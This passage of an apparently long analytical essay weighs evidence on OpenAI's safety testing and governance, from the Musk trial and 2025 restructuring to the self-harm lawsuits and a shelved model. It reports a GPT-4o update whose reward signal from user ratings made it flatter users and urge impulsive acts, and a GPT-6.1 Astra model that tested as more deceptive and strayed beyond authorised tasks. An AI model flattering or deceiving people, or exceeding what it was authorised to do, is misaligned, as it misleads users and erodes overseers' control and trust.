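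The three witnesses are not fully independent, because Murati supplied much of Sutskever's evidence and Sutskever prompted the board to act. Toner also had some grounds of her own. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved one.

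Altman disputed these accounts of his character. On 12 May he told the court that he considered himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien reported. An earlier inquiry by an outside law firm had found a breakdown of trust between him and the old board, but nothing that required his removal.

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that their finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

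### How far an oath helps

Sworn testimony has advantages over the anonymous quotations in the press. The witnesses gave their names, risked prosecution if they lied, and answered questions from lawyers on both sides. Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked Murati's claims, the kind of admission a reader can never get from an unnamed source in a newspaper.

Two of the farewell notes from 2024 gave no hint of grievances that appear in the testimony. Murati thanked Altman for his trust and support, but later testified that he had undermined her. Sutskever praised OpenAI's leadership six months after telling the board that Altman should go. He may have changed his mind, and both may have meant their kind words. Still, the polite notes from McGrew, Zoph and Schulman are weak evidence that they had no grievances.

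The witnesses had interests too. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported that Sutskever is one of OpenAI's largest known individual shareholders and, according to OpenAI's lawyer, has been estranged from Altman and Brockman since 2023. He therefore had a reason to protect the company as well as a reason to criticise Altman. Murati now leads a competing start-up. Some of her most damaging answers were also just "yes" to a lawyer's question, which is less informative than an account in her own words.

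More important, these witnesses mostly described Altman's conduct up to November 2023, while the Journal reported on the company ten months later. Their testimony makes it more believable that executives were still fighting in 2024, because Altman was still in charge and Murati still worked for him, but it doesn't show what happened that year. People outside the newsroom also can't tell whether Murati, Sutskever or people close to them had already talked to Seetharaman. If they had, the article and the testimony would agree partly because they came from the same people.

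## What happened after the report

OpenAI closed its funding round on 2 October 2024, five days after the Journal published Seetharaman's article. Despite the resignations, it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, slightly more than the figures under discussion in September. By May 2025 OpenAI valued itself at $300 billion, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*.

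The money that investors put into OpenAI is strong evidence against the fear that the company would collapse. But it has little bearing on whether the company was being torn apart, because investors were paying for ChatGPT's future profits, which could grow even as researchers quarrelled and left.

### Who controls the company

OpenAI went ahead with its September 2024 plans for a benefit corporation and an end to the cap on returns, but dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Altman told employees on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. He said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former OpenAI employees and others had petitioned the two attorneys general to block the original plan.

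OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the nonprofit owns 26% of the new corporation and Microsoft owns 27%. The nonprofit's stake is worth $130 billion, which implies that the whole corporation is worth about $500 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. These formal powers are substantial, but the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so to a large extent they supervise themselves.

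Investors got most of what they wanted. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on OpenAI restructuring and lifting the cap on investors' profits. Altman conceded that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but said the compromise easily met OpenAI's needs.

The petitions are relevant to the Journal's claim about business. In 2024, those who feared that OpenAI was abandoning its founding principles were mostly anonymous staff. Within months, former employees were taking much the same complaint to public officials. This makes it more believable that the fear was sincere and fairly common, though it doesn't show that Murati, McGrew or Zoph shared it.

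### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to TechBriefly's summary, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report drew on eight people, some of them staff and others outside testers. One, who was testing the reasoning model o3, called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Sources also said that testers had found some of GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months of testing.

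The quality of the testing also drew complaints. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI's most demanding misuse tests gave a model extra training for the misuse in question, but the company had run them only on older and less capable models. It had also tested unfinished versions of models. OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the versions it released, and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

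Heidecke has a point, because the number of days is a crude measure when software can repeat in hours what once took people weeks. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and the late discoveries about GPT-4 suggest that people need time to find those.

In July 2024, after the rushed GPT-4o tests, OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future. If the sources for the Financial Times report on o3 were right, OpenAI was breaking that promise nine months later. Because the report was about o3, it is not evidence about GPT-4o.

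### Persuasion leaves the framework

On 15 April 2025, days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified, but persuasion did not. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

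In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's reasoning that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and called it "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI could hardly call the risk unmeasurable, since it had measured GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions. The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions usually shift slowly and most of the effect in the voice study had faded within a week.

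In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a release, and that it is a vaguer and less clearly harmful danger than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, had found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. But Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, said the danger may be greater for children and people in authoritarian states.

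Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their models came close to posing them. Her objection is the most relevant to the GPT-4o dispute, because persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had rated that model above low. But there is no evidence that the disputed ratings prompted the change.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, where its limit had been medium. The change is smaller than it appears, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Under the new policy, OpenAI rates a model's capability and separately judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the framework no longer required tests of specially trained versions, which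 was a clearer retreat.

OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to admit the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The clause still makes competition a stated reason for relaxing the rules, whereas the Journal's sources had described it as an informal pressure on testing.

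### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a candid account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

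During training, a model learns to produce answers that score well on a set of reward signals. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

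As in the Journal's account of May 2024, some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts and the company launched anyway. But OpenAI did not attribute the mistake to a lack of time. It had failed to build the right test and then discounted the people who noticed something wrong but could not measure it. The update also came after several other major revisions of GPT-4o, so its faults are weak evidence about the model OpenAI tested in 2024. The persuasion studies would probably have missed the problem too, because they measured changes in political opinion. OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block future launches, even when its figures looked good.

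### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google's event.

The complaint attributes the one-week figure to unnamed "reports". Its details match the Washington Post's July 2024 article, including the launch party planned before the tests and the preparedness representative's word "squeezed". The lawyers add that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, but give no source. In Fortune's account, Murati told the staff that the date could not move. She may have been passing on Altman's decision, but that would need evidence.

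Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, represents Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, in a 2026 suit. Its *Complaint* quotes a tester "involved in the process" as calling the shorter testing of GPT-4o "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". The footnote cites the Financial Times report of April 2025, in which the tester was talking about o3. The *Complaint* also presents the same tester's remark that testing had been more thorough "when it was less important" as a comment on GPT-4o.

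A complaint sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove. If the plaintiffs learned of the one-week test from the Post, the Post's sources are still the only sources for it, however many suits repeat the claim. The same caution applies to the suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and also of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. The suits are not eight separate confirmations, because the states share the same lawyers and large passages of their complaints are identical.

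The Raines' lawyers make one argument about testing that doesn't depend on press reports. They cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, which compares that model with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. The inference is plausible and, if correct, would point to a more serious failing than a short deadline, since extra weeks of the same tests would not have exposed the weakness. The catastrophic-risk tests at the centre of the Journal's report did not cover self-harm.

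OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. According to The Decoder, the company argued in its court filing that he had broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. PolitiFact reported that OpenAI also said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used the chatbot. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025), the family's lawyer complained that the filing ignored the claim about a rushed launch. Even if it did, OpenAI did not admit the claim by leaving it out of a first reply, and the company had already defended its testing to the Post and Fortune.

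On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in its *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, grouped the Raine case with 11 others and recommended San Francisco as the venue. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The judge paused the cases until a coordinating trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law expected the four suits it filed in October to join the group. At the start of December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

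The plaintiffs may yet obtain the evidence about May 2024 that their complaints lack. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material, they could get the dates of the GPT-4o tests, the messages about the launch date, and perhaps the higher persuasion ratings that OpenAI rejected.

### A model held back

Two years after Seetharaman's article, the Journal reported that OpenAI had made a very different decision about testing and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

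By shelving the model, OpenAI did what it had promised after the flattering update, when it listed deception among the faults that should block a launch. The decision is also fairly strong evidence about the company in 2026, because holding back a finished model costs money and helps competitors. The loss was limited, though, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

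OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence of how careful it was with GPT-4o in May 2024. By the time of the decision, OpenAI was applying different standards to a far more capable model and faced pending lawsuits over an earlier one. It might have made the same decision whether it had been careful all along or had been careless with GPT-4o and learned from it.

In mid-November 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (2026) said that each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo and METR had examined GPT-4o only after its launch. If assessors had been inside the company in May 2024, with persuasion in their scope, they might have been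 able to say, independently of OpenAI, whether the higher ratings came from a faulty test.
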